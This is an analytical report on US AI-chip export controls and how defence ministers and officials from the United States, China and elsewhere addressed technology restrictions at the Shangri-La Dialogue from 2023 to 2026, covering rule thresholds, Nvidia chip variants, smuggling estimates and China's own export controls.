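# Chip export controls and technology decoupling at the Shangri-La Dialogue

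## The forum and the chip controls

The Shangri-La Dialogue is an annual conference on security in Asia. For three days around the start of June, defence ministers, senior officers and analysts meet at the Shangri-La Hotel in Singapore to give speeches and answer questions. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), based in London, has run the meeting since 2002 with the backing of the Singapore government.

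In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, processors powerful enough to train or run large AI models. Delegates at the Dialogue have argued about technology restrictions ever since. American officials present the restrictions as protection against a military threat, Chinese officials describe them as an attempt to contain China, and Southeast Asian governments worry that the dispute will hurt them. Speakers often make these points without mentioning chips, so readers will follow them more easily if they know the forum's purpose and the rules in force at each meeting.

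### How the Dialogue works

IISS (2024) counted 581 delegates in 50 national delegations at that year's meeting, including 32 government ministers and 25 chiefs of defence. More than half of all delegates were senior officials or officers, and most of the rest were executives, researchers and journalists. Arms makers such as Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems sponsor the event, and in 2024 so did the computing companies Google, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Palantir.

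A head of state or government opens the meeting with a keynote address. Ministers then speak to all the delegates in plenary sessions, and smaller panels, called special sessions, run in parallel with each other. Lalit Kapur (2023), in *Tensions at the Shangri-La Dialogue*, counted seven plenaries and six smaller sessions in June 2023, all on the record. The American and Chinese defence ministers each had a plenary to themselves that year.

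Most speakers are government officials, but analysts and journalists can also ask questions from the floor. In 2024 President Ferdinand Marcos Jr of the Philippines took questions from a Chinese major general, a *Financial Times* correspondent and a young Filipino analyst. His speech had addressed the confrontation in the South China Sea indirectly, but under questioning he said that the wilful killing of a Filipino citizen would come very close to an act of war. Such answers are often more specific than the prepared text, which matters for chip controls because ministers tend to discuss them in general terms.

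Delegates to the Dialogue have no draft agreement to negotiate and need not agree on a closing statement. Any bargaining happens in private meetings on the sidelines, of which IISS arranged 91 in 2024. A speech in Singapore is therefore good evidence of the position a government wants others to hear, but much weaker evidence of what it will do. The record of Chinese statements is also thinner for 2025 and 2026, because Beijing sent no high-level delegation in those years.

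### Why defence ministers discuss a trade rule

An export control is a government rule that requires exporters to get a licence, which the government may refuse, before sending listed goods or technology abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers the controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. In *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security’s (BIS) rule*, Thea Kendler (2022), then the assistant secretary in charge of export administration, repeated a national commission's description of AI as "the quintessential 'dual-use' technology".

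The Defense Department also helps make these decisions. Commerce keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) describes the committee that decides who goes on it. Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

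The controls affect AI by limiting compute, the computing power available for training and running AI models. When someone asked how the October 2022 rule defined AI, Kendler replied that it had no definition and relied on the chip's technical parameters. This makes the rule easier to apply, because a chip's parameters are listed on its data sheet, while there is no comparable record of how a buyer intends to use it. It also means that a hospital and a missile designer face the same licence requirement.

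Biden administration officials called their approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a short list of sensitive technologies. In a speech at Stanford University (*Remarks of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*), Kendler (2023) denied that the aim was decoupling, the deliberate separation of two economies' technology, trade or supply chains. The scope of the controls depends on the thresholds set by the Commerce Department, which has changed them several times.

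### What the October 2022 rule covered

The rule took effect in three steps, on 7, 12 and 21 October 2022. Chipmaking tools came first. Exporters now needed a licence to send China certain machines made only in the United States, and to send any American tool or component to a Chinese plant capable of advanced production. Kendler gave the cut-offs:

- for logic chips, which do the calculating, non-planar transistor designs at 16 or 14 nanometres or below
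- for DRAM, a computer's working memory, a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less
- for NAND flash, used for storage, 128 layers or more

Items for building Chinese chipmaking equipment also needed a licence.

Five days later, the controls extended to services, closing off a supply of expertise as well as machines. American citizens, permanent residents and companies organised under US law now needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when the goods involved were not American.

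The limits on the chips themselves, on computers containing them, and on parts for Chinese supercomputers applied from 21 October. The rule defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion calculations a second) at 64-bit precision within a set volume. Most advanced AI chips are made outside the United States, mainly in Taiwan, so an ordinary export rule would not cover them. Commerce therefore extended its "foreign direct product" rules, which bring a foreign-made item under American jurisdiction if it is made with certain American technology, software or equipment.

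Most applicants faced a "presumption of denial", meaning officials would refuse a licence by default. Plants in China owned by American or allied companies got case-by-case review instead. The bureau expected the chip controls to add about 1,600 licence applications a year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave largely military reasons for the controls. It said China was using advanced computing to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence. China was also using supercomputers to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, according to the bureau. Its most concrete example was the National University of Defense Technology, which had built the TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 supercomputers with American processors. The bureau believed that both machines were used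 for nuclear explosive work. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

Commerce also cited "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing barriers between its civilian industry and its armed forces. Checking the buyer achieves little if a civilian buyer may pass a chip to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), so the bureau chose to control the whole class of chip.

### How Nvidia's A800 passed the test

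Under the October 2022 rule a chip needed a licence for China only if it met two conditions together.

The first condition was about computing power. The number of operations the chip could perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, had to be at least 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers meets this threshold, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The second condition was that the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Training a large model takes many processors working together, and slow links between them slow down the whole group.

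Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for these chips, rates its A100 at 312 trillion operations a second. Multiplying 312 by the 16-bit length of those operations gives 4,992, which is 4% above the threshold. The chip's links run at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly at the threshold for transfer speed. The A100 therefore needed a licence.

Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which it had designed to stay within the threshold. Only the link speed changed, falling from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, according to a product guide from Lenovo Press. The calculating score stayed at 4,992, but a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, and the A800 met just one. A company spokesperson quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls* said that the chip passed the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram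 it to exceed the limit.

A year later Commerce changed the test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some chips below the old limits could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The revision dropped the link-speed limit and kept the calculating score, renamed "total processing performance". A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to bring a chip designed or marketed for data centres under the controls, and the A800 scored 4,992.

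The bureau also foresaw that buyers would next try to get around the controls by buying a larger number of smaller chips, so it added a second threshold, for chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Density is roughly the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip scoring 2,400 on 400 square millimetres has a density of 6 and needs a licence, although its score is only half the main threshold. Chips in a band below these figures could still go to China if the exporter notified Commerce and Commerce raised no objection within 25 days.

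The revision was due to take effect on 17 November 2023. On 23 October the government told Nvidia that the requirement applied immediately to its most powerful data-centre chips, including the A800, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). This closed a gap that had been open for about a year.

The same revision extended licence requirements to dozens of countries besides China. Nvidia (2023) told investors that these included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Commerce said it would generally approve sales to countries not under an American arms embargo, but would presume denial if the buyer's parent company was headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going.

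### The rules in force at each Dialogue

Commerce corrected the 2023 rules in April 2024 and issued a larger package that December. That package extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips, and to more chipmaking tools. It also added about 140 names to the Entity List.

In its last days, the Biden administration extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to most of the world through the "diffusion" rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), with exceptions for close allies and ceilings on sales to many other countries. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

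US policy towards China itself then centred on two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the H200. Nvidia designed the H20 to meet the 2023 test. It scored about 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which one of the lower limits began. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence anyway. It reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. The H200 is far more powerful, with a score of nearly 16,000. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell it to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% cut. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced the presumption of denial for chips of that class with case-by-case review.

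A complaint about American technology restrictions therefore referred to different things in different years.

| Dialogue | US chip controls on China at the time | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 June 2023 | October 2022 test: score of 4,800 and links of 600 gigabytes a second | A100 needed a licence; A800 did not |
| 31 May–2 June 2024 | October 2023 test: score of 4,800, or 1,600 with high density | A800 needed a licence; H20 did not |
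| 30 May–1 June 2025 | Same test, plus the December 2024 additions and the H20 requirement | H20 needed a licence; the diffusion rule was 17 days dead |
| May 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 class, adopted that January | Exporters could seek licences for chips scoring over three times the 2023 threshold |

The controls grew tighter over the first three meetings. By the fourth, Washington was prepared to license a chip much more powerful than the A100, which it had first set out to block. That is hard to reconcile with American speakers' description of the original thresholds as a security necessity, or with the claim that Washington only ever tightens the controls.

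The latest change came on 16 November, after the 2026 Dialogue. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reported that Commerce restricted chip exports to the overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent compute, and extended licence requirements to companies in Singapore and four other countries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that the rule took effect on 19 November. As of December 2026, a Chinese company may hope for a licence to buy an H200 but faces new obstacles to renting better chips abroad. China also has its own export controls.

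## The American case and the link between compute and military AI

The American case for the chip controls starts with the fact that a large computing cluster can do both civilian and military work. Without any change to the hardware, the same processors that train a chatbot can train a model to search satellite images, find flaws in software, rank targets or test weapon designs. A Chinese company can also help the PLA without handing over its chips, by lending it computing time or giving it a finished model.

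Chips are also the easiest ingredient to withhold. Software and published methods are easy to copy, and researchers change employers, but only a few factories in the world make advanced processors, and a large model needs thousands of them. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the aim in a speech in September 2022, three weeks before the first controls. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but in advanced chips it now needed "as large of a lead as possible". On this reasoning, the controls can succeed even if China eventually catches up. For example, if American models can find a type of software flaw a year before Chinese models can, American companies have a year to fix it.

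The Trump administration has also argued for selling some American technology to China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to it.

Sullivan and Lutnick were both speaking in the United States. American officials in Singapore have said much less about chips.

### Avril Haines and the 2023 session

The 2023 Dialogue, held less than eight months after the October 2022 controls were introduced, began with a special session called "Security Implications of Cyber and Technological Competition". The Diplomat's *At SLD 2023, ASEAN Defense Officials Must Tackle Tech Issues* (2023) recommended the session in advance to the defence agencies of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Avril Haines, then US director of national intelligence, was on the panel.

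In the abridged exchange in Bloomberg News' *Here Are Questions China's Army Asked at Singapore Defense Forum*, Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao of the PLA asked Haines how she judged the dangers to world security from ChatGPT and related AI, and how China and the United States might work together on them. He then defended Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company whose equipment Washington had urged other countries to avoid over fears of spying. Zhu asked how many people in the room had used Huawei products, and said the company wanted to cooperate and learn what the security problems really were.

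Haines answered that the United States was still evaluating ChatGPT, including what it meant for society and for threats such as deepfakes and election interference. She said she "absolutely" thought Americans should be talking to China and others to understand the issues and how each side thought about them. Nobody on the panel answered the question about Huawei. Bloomberg News pointed out that moderators at the Dialogue collect several questions before the speakers respond. A speaker can easily pass over one, so the silence is weak evidence of anything.

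Export controls appear in the article only in a background note by Bloomberg's journalists. Neither Zhu nor Haines brought them up in the published exchange. Zhu's remark on Huawei defended the security of the company's own products, which is a separate dispute, though both he and Huawei have a connection to the one over chips. Huawei designs China's main alternative to Nvidia's processors, and Zhu is a researcher at the National University of Defense Technology, whose supercomputers the Commerce Department had cited as a reason for the controls.

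Haines's examples don't support the case for controls much either. Making a deepfake takes a small fraction of the compute needed to train a leading model, and a propagandist can use a model someone else has trained.

### Austin, Hegseth and the 2024 session on AI

Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, spoke the next morning. He did not mention chips or export controls in his speech, *A Shared Vision for the Indo-Pacific* (Austin, 2023), or in his answers to questions. He came closest when John Chipman, then head of IISS, asked what AI, quantum computing and uncrewed vehicles could contribute to deterrence in Asia. Austin said the Pentagon was pursuing AI, quantum computing and edge computing (processing data close to where a sensor collects it) so that American forces could deter a war and be "dominant in any future contest". He had appointed a chief digital and AI officer to bring the work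 together, and called American industry a strategic advantage.

Austin described what the United States would build but did not discuss what it would stop China from buying. He listed "the free flow of commerce and ideas" among the region's principles but did not explain why chip controls were an exception.

Austin endorsed the same principle in 2024, in a speech about a growing "convergence" among American partners. The IISS summary covers a missile interceptor to be developed with Japan and jet engines to be produced with India, but does not mention chips. BENS's *Highlights from the 2024 Shangri-La Dialogue* (2024), which staff at an association of American business executives compiled separately, does not mention them either. Summaries this short could have omitted a passing remark, but they probably would have included a sustained defence of the controls. Austin's trip did involve technology.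 The day before the speech, he watched officials sign a memorandum between the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and Singapore's defence ministry, according to US Indo-Pacific Command (2024).

IISS also held a special session that year called "AI, cyber defence and future warfare". General Timothy Haugh, the head of US Cyber Command, opened it by describing the American approach as responsible, ethical and secure, in contrast to countries that want to use AI to control their societies. He pointed to a political declaration on military AI that 55 countries had endorsed, and to the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency. In the IISS summary, Haugh discussed how governments use AI but not how much compute they have.

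The other speakers raised different concerns. Lieutenant General Ahsan Gulrez of Pakistan described the risks that arise as smaller states, armed groups and technology companies gain access to new technologies, but also wanted international rules to promote "accessibility" for AI. That aim is hard to reconcile with a policy of withholding chips, although IISS does not record him making the connection. Admiral Rob Bauer, chair of NATO's military committee, pointed out that modern war still involves trenches, artillery and human soldiers. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, said that AI's influence on targeting already exceeded what human minds could follow, and called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Dong Jun, the Chinese defence minister, brought up technology restrictions in plenary the next morning.

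Pete Hegseth took a harsher line on China than Austin had, but he did not mention chips, export controls or AI in his prepared speech (Hegseth 2025, *Remarks by Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth at the 2025 Shangri-La Dialogue*). He said that China used its cyber capabilities "to steal technology and attack critical infrastructure", and he warned about economic dependence on China in general terms. The charge of theft matters for chip policy because anyone who steals a finished model avoids the cost of training it. Hegseth also announced a project with American partners to set common standards for small drones and find secure suppliers for their critical parts.

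By 2026 AI had become hard to avoid in Singapore. Mothership's *No more 'freeloading', China's delegation, war in an AI age* (2026), by reporters who watched nearly every session, names Hegseth's address as the exception to the talk of AI. According to Hubenko's *Hegseth says 'no state, including China,' to dominate Asia* (2026), the main news from the address was his alarm at China's military build-up and his demand that Asian allies spend 3.5% of GDP on defence. His own government had opened the way to H200 sales to China four months earlier, so he would have been badly placed to argue for denying it compute.

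### The 2026 panel on strategic stability

The fullest discussion of AI in combat came at a 2026 special session on threats to strategic stability, a term usually associated with nuclear weapons. Major General Meng Xiangqing, a professor at the PLA's National Defense University, analysed the opening days of that year's war with Iran and, according to Mothership, said the United States and Israel had used AI to select more than a thousand targets. He thought such tools might make armed forces more effective but could also push a war out of control.

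Lieutenant General Nauman Zakria, who commands Pakistan's rocket force, explained how that might happen. Officers describe a combat decision as a loop in which a commander observes, orients, decides and acts. Zakria said AI shortens the loop until "a human can't evaluate the situation fast enough", and people then act irrationally. General Onno Eichelsheim, the Dutch chief of defence, agreed that AI carried a huge risk of escalation but said armed forces were already using it and would continue. The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat at Asia's premier defense* reports that the Pentagon had confirmed using "advanced AI tools" to sift data and speed up targeting in the Iran campaign, which had struck more than 13,000 targets.

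So a Chinese general described the military value of AI more concretely than the American defence secretaries had at the same forum. But his example concerned a country with abundant compute, so it does not show how much less the PLA could do with fewer or weaker chips. Neither report of the panel mentions any discussion of chip controls.

### From chips to trained models

The American argument links chips to weapons in a series of steps. The first, that developers need large numbers of good chips to train a leading model, has solid support.

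DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. The H800 was a less powerful version of the H100, as the A800 was of the A100. A Chinese developer had produced a competitive model with hardware that Washington initially allowed. Yet DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that year that the company's problem had never been money but the chip bans. Liang had an interest in complaining, but that alone does not discredit his account, because anyone the controls affected would have the same interest.

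Smuggling has made up part of China's chip shortage. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about the trade. Prosecutors have documented smaller quantities. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At about $30,000 each, that is some 5,000 chips, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

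Chinese manufacturers supply the rest. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. If he and the smuggling researchers were both roughly right, illegal imports nearly equaled Huawei's entire output. These figures support the claim that the controls restrict compute. They also show how much the restriction depends on customs enforcement in third countries.

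### How long a shortage of compute delays a rival

A developer with fewer chips can wait for more efficient algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so reaching a given level of performance takes about a sixth as much compute as it did a year earlier.

Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of the compute of an American one and wants to match a model that the American has just finished. It must wait until better methods have cut the compute required to a tenth. If the wait is *t* years, then

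6^*t* = 10, so *t* = log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years,

or a little over 15 months. With half the compute the wait would be under five months, and with a hundredth it would be about 31. Even a very severe shortage buys a limited amount of time against any fixed capability, which is why the result measures delay and not denial.

Over the same 15 months, the American developer's methods also become ten times as efficient, so when the Chinese developer reaches the old target, the American has ten times as much effective compute as before. If neither side adds hardware, the gap stays at 15 months indefinitely. If the American doubles its hardware and the Chinese developer cannot, the ratio becomes 20 to 1 and the gap grows to about 20 months. The controls could thus keep China permanently behind the frontier without keeping any particular capability from it for long.

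This assumes that both developers share the same improvements in method. If secrecy limited the Chinese developer's progress to threefold a year, its wait would rise to 25 months. Open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download, eliminate the wait for their level of capability because they are already trained.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years, and that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so about 30,000 of them running at 40% of that speed could do 10^26 operations in 100 days. The middle estimate for a single year's smuggling is well above 30,000 chips, though one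 buyer would have to collect them all.

Anthropic has campaigned for strict chip controls, so Kaplan had no obvious motive for playing down the compute behind its models. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, most of which fail, and the final training run uses only part of the compute. A developer short of chips can copy other people's improvements but will make fewer of its own. The sixfold rate therefore seems too high for a follower whose rivals have stopped publishing, and the 15-month figure is probably best read as a lower estimate for such a developer.

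### From models to weapons

The evidence is thinnest for the last step, from a capable model to something the PLA can use. Reuters reviewed Chinese procurement records, patents and research papers in October 2025. It found about a dozen PLA tenders from that year that referred to DeepSeek's models, and an autonomous military vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that ran on them. Patent applications from military-linked institutes, some as recent as June 2025, cited Nvidia chips subject to American export controls.

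These records support the American claim that civilian technology reaches the PLA. They are much weaker evidence of capability, because a tender shows what an army wants to buy and a patent may never lead to a working product. Reuters also could not establish whether the Nvidia chips entered China before or after the controls. Nvidia replied that small quantities of old, second-hand chips enabled nothing new. This is a fair point about a laboratory with a few A100s, but it is less convincing about a data centre with thousands.

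Some military uses of AI need very little compute. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, including some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an open-weight Llama model from the American company Meta for military intelligence work. The model had 13 billion parameters, the numbers set in training. At 16 bits each, they take up 26 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single A100. No plausible chip control could stop an army from running a model of that size.

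A drone model that recognises vehicles from the air can also be small enough to run on a cheap onboard processor, far below the thresholds for advanced AI chips. According to The Next Web, Ukrainian forces have used machine learning models trained on years of battlefield footage to identify targets, coordinate drones and anticipate Russian attacks. Ukraine does not have much compute, but it has the footage and can test the results in war. Restrictions on data-centre chips would do little to hold back Chinese drone software.

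Targeting on the scale of the Iran campaign is different because a headquarters may want thousands of copies of a capable model reading intercepts, comparing images and checking one another's work at the same time. Each copy uses chips for as long as it runs, so with a tenth of the hardware, the PLA could run about a tenth as many copies of the same model. Better algorithms would not close that gap if both sides had them, so it could remain even after Chinese developers matched the American model.

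## China's objections to technology restrictions

Chinese officials say that the military danger is a pretext and that the United States restricts chips to stay ahead of a competitor. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, gave what became the standard version of this objection on 8 October 2022, the day after the first controls took effect. She said Washington was abusing export controls to keep its "sci-tech hegemony".

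China argues that the controls stretch "national security" to cover ordinary commerce, because the processors that can train a military model are also used in hospitals, factories and weather forecasting. It says the controls deny poorer countries the chance to develop and break supply chains that companies in several countries built together. It also says they divide Asia into blocs, because Washington asks its allies to adopt matching rules. By early 2023, Japan and the Netherlands, which make most of the advanced chipmaking tools that American companies do not, had agreed to restrict sales to China.

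China challenged the US chip export controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022. Trade rules let a government restrict goods that go "directly or indirectly" to a military establishment. The United States replied that the WTO should not judge questions of national security.

### Li Shangfu in 2023

On the last day of the 2023 Dialogue, General Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, accused "some country" of frequently imposing unilateral sanctions and of pushing NATO-like alliances that would hold the region hostage. According to Xinhua's *Chinese defense minister elaborates on China's new security initiative* (2023), he said Asia needed "big pies" of open cooperation, not "small cliques that are self-serving and exclusive".

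Li does not appear to have discussed technology restrictions. Xinhua and Mothership (2023) both summarized the speech point by point, and neither mentions chips, export controls or AI. Xinhua's account uses the word "technologies" once, when Li accuses an unnamed country of transferring nuclear weapon technologies to a non-nuclear state. Mothership took this as a possible reference to the submarines promised to Australia. Li came closer to the chip dispute when he called for a "just and equitable environment for development", but his examples were mostly about wars, bases and alliances, and reading chip controls into the speech requires drawing on other Chinese statements.

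In 2018 the United States sanctioned Li and the military procurement department he then ran for buying Russian fighter aircraft and missile equipment. The sanctions denied the department American export licences, but their purpose was to punish dealings with Russia. China refused a meeting between Li and Lloyd Austin in Singapore, and its foreign ministry told Washington to "correct wrong practice" first. Austin dismissed the complaint, saying that Russia had surely sanctioned him too and that he could still talk to its defence minister if he wanted (Bloomberg, 2023).

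China also used economic pressure. The South China Morning Post's *Shangri-La Dialogue* lists unofficial Chinese trade embargoes against Australia, Canada, Lithuania, South Korea and Taiwan. Two weeks before Li spoke, China's internet regulator had barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron. It cited security risks but published no details.

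### Dong Jun in 2024

Li's successor, Admiral Dong Jun, was much more specific. Early in his speech on 2 June 2024, he said that the region would not support decoupling, broken supply chains or "a small yard with high fences", according to the IISS summary. Biden administration officials used that phrase for their own technology controls, so Dong was almost certainly referring to those, although the summary does not mention chips.

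Dong returned to the subject in the last of his six recommendations for regional security. He said that on emerging technologies, countries should reject "overstretching the concept of national security" and should not hold back other countries' development "by imposing technology blockades". This is the clearest Chinese statement on the issue from the four Dialogues. Its weakness is that Dong offered no way to tell when a government has overstretched the concept, and no American official would defend overstretching it.

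Nobody in the audience responded to either technology remark. Josh Rogin of the *Washington Post* asked about Taiwan, and Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, asked about clashes with the Philippines at Second Thomas Shoal. Chung Min Lee, who chairs the IISS advisory council, asked how anyone could trust China when its actions contradicted its words. He cited Chinese cyber activity, nuclear weapons and the South China Sea, and Dong responded about the South China Sea. Mothership's (2024) long account of the speech omitted both technology remarks. The closest thing to a reply came about three hours later, when Singapore's defence minister, Ng Eng Hen, noted that China had banned exports of the technology for making rare-earth magnets (MINDEF, 2024).

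Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, also spoke that year, in a session on deterrence and reassurance. The Takshashila Institution's *China’s Vision for Global Security* found stark differences between his positions and Dong's, and inferred that there was an intense debate inside China. The comparison concerned security in general, so it does not show whether Chinese officials disagree about technology.

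Dong made another statement, about Ukraine, that bears on the chip dispute. Report's *China never supplied weapons to parties in Ukrainian conflict* (2024), which relies on the Russian agency TASS, quotes him as saying that China had "established strict control" over dual-use exports. Mothership reports a stronger version, that China had never provided dual-use items to either side. The weaker version is easier to defend and matches what China Daily (2024) says he told Austin in private two days earlier. China had put some drones under export control in September 2023. RSIS (2025), a Singapore research school, reported that Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, still accused China at the 2025 Dialogue of supplying dual-use technologies to Russia.

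In either version, Dong accepted that a government may restrict dual-use goods for security reasons, so his disagreement with Washington is over which goods and buyers to restrict.

### Two meetings without a Chinese minister

China sent 34 delegates in 2024, 29 of them from the PLA, according to China Daily. Defence Minister Dong Jun did not attend in 2025 or 2026. In his absence, China gave no plenary speech and had no delegate senior enough to answer for its non-military policy.

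Rear Admiral Hu Gangfeng, a vice president of the PLA's National Defense University, rejected unilateralism and bullying in his opening remarks at a 2025 special session on maritime security, CGTN (2025) reported. No one mentioned chips or export controls in the questions and answers, which appear in IISS's *Cooperative Maritime Security in the Asia-Pacific* (2025). Three journalists asked why China's defence minister had not come, and Hu called the absence "a completely normal work arrangement". An analyst from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute asked the panel about cyber threats at sea, but Hu spent his closing minute on the minister's absence. He did urge Britain to join China in safeguarding international trade rules, and he praised Zheng He, a fifteenth-century Chinese admiral, for spreading "advanced technology" on his voyages.

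In the week before the meeting, the United States had ordered the main suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling to China without a licence. Hu could have raised this, but a session on coast guards was a poor place to do so. Dong made his own complaints in September 2025 at the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference that China hosts in Beijing. He warned against protectionism and "coercing others to take sides", according to Shepparton News.

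In 2026 the Chinese delegation directed most of its criticism at Japan, according to Asia Society's *China 5* (2026). Major General Meng Xiangqing, who had spoken on the strategic stability panel about AI targeting in Iran, treated new technology as a problem for arms control. CGTN (2026) reported his call for the five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate a treaty on mutual no-first-use. Wang Dong, a Chinese professor, publicly questioned Pete Hegseth about American forces in South Korea, according to Peking University iGCU's *Wang Dong* (2026). Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, discussed the meeting afterwards on a Tsinghua University podcast. The introduction to CISS's *Shangri-La Dialogue 2026* (2026) lists regional security and relations with Washington as its subjects and does not mention technology.

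The timing may explain some of this restraint. The American and Chinese presidents had just met in Beijing, which gave Chinese delegates more reason to avoid a quarrel than in 2024. They also had less to complain about, because Washington was by then willing to consider licences for the H200.

### The American reply and China's own controls

Jake Sullivan had rejected the phrase "technology blockade" more than a year before Dong used it in Singapore. In an April 2023 speech in Washington, he said the controls were tailored measures focused on "a narrow slice of technology" and on a few countries intent on challenging the United States militarily.

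Trade figures give some support to the view that US controls have not cut China off from chips in general. Chinese customs data show chip imports rising from about $349 billion in 2023 to about $386 billion in 2024. These totals can mislead, though, because a few billion dollars' worth of AI processors may matter more than all the chips in washing machines, and some Chinese buyers were stockpiling.

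American officials' own statements have also supported China's case. Sullivan wanted "as large of a lead as possible", and anything that slows China down widens that lead. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary whose department wrote the chip rules in 2022, was more direct. She told CNBC in 2021 that the United States needed to work with Europe if it wanted to "slow down China's rate of innovation".

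China, meanwhile, was building its own system of export controls, mostly on minerals whose production it dominates. These include rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for electric motors, missiles and fighter aircraft.

| Date | Chinese measure | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, used in chips and radar | Three days after the Netherlands published its limits on chipmaking tools |
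| December 2023 | Ban on exporting rare-earth magnet technology | Two months after the revised American chip test |
| December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | A day after the American package on memory and tools |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them | Two days after President Trump announced new tariffs |
| October 2025 | Licences for foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths | Ten days after the United States extended its Entity List to subsidiaries |
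| October 2026 | Draft controls on 23 AI technologies | A month before the American limits on rented compute |

China's commerce ministry justified the mineral controls on national security grounds. Yet four of the six measures came within ten days of a foreign restriction or tariff. That timing looks much more like retaliation than the result of a separate study of military risks.

The October 2025 rule also copied the American method of controlling goods made abroad. It would have required a licence from Beijing for products in which Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the value. Officials were to decide case by case on licences for use in logic chips at 14 nanometres or below and in AI with potential military applications. That November, China suspended the rule for a year, before most of it took effect.

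The draft of 16 October 2026 extends the system to AI itself. It covers technologies for models, agents and computing clusters, and would restrict deploying certain models overseas but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). It exempts technology that developers have already made public. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse, which is similar to Sullivan's defence of the American list. Exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final version takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

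Dong's charge of overstretching also applies to Beijing's own doctrine. Xi Jinping's "holistic" concept of national security covered eleven fields when he introduced it in 2014, including culture, ecology and technology. The government restated the concept in a white paper 18 days before the 2025 Dialogue. Erickson (2025) posted the white paper with a rough English translation in *New White Paper*. The breadth of this doctrine makes it hard for China to object to security-based export controls as such, though it does not make the American controls narrower or better justified.

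### Security measure or containment

A security measure is meant to deny a rival some military ability, while containment is meant to hold back the rival's whole economy. One rule can do both, and the officials who wrote it may have wanted both. Their motives are hard to establish, but the design and use of the controls offer some evidence.

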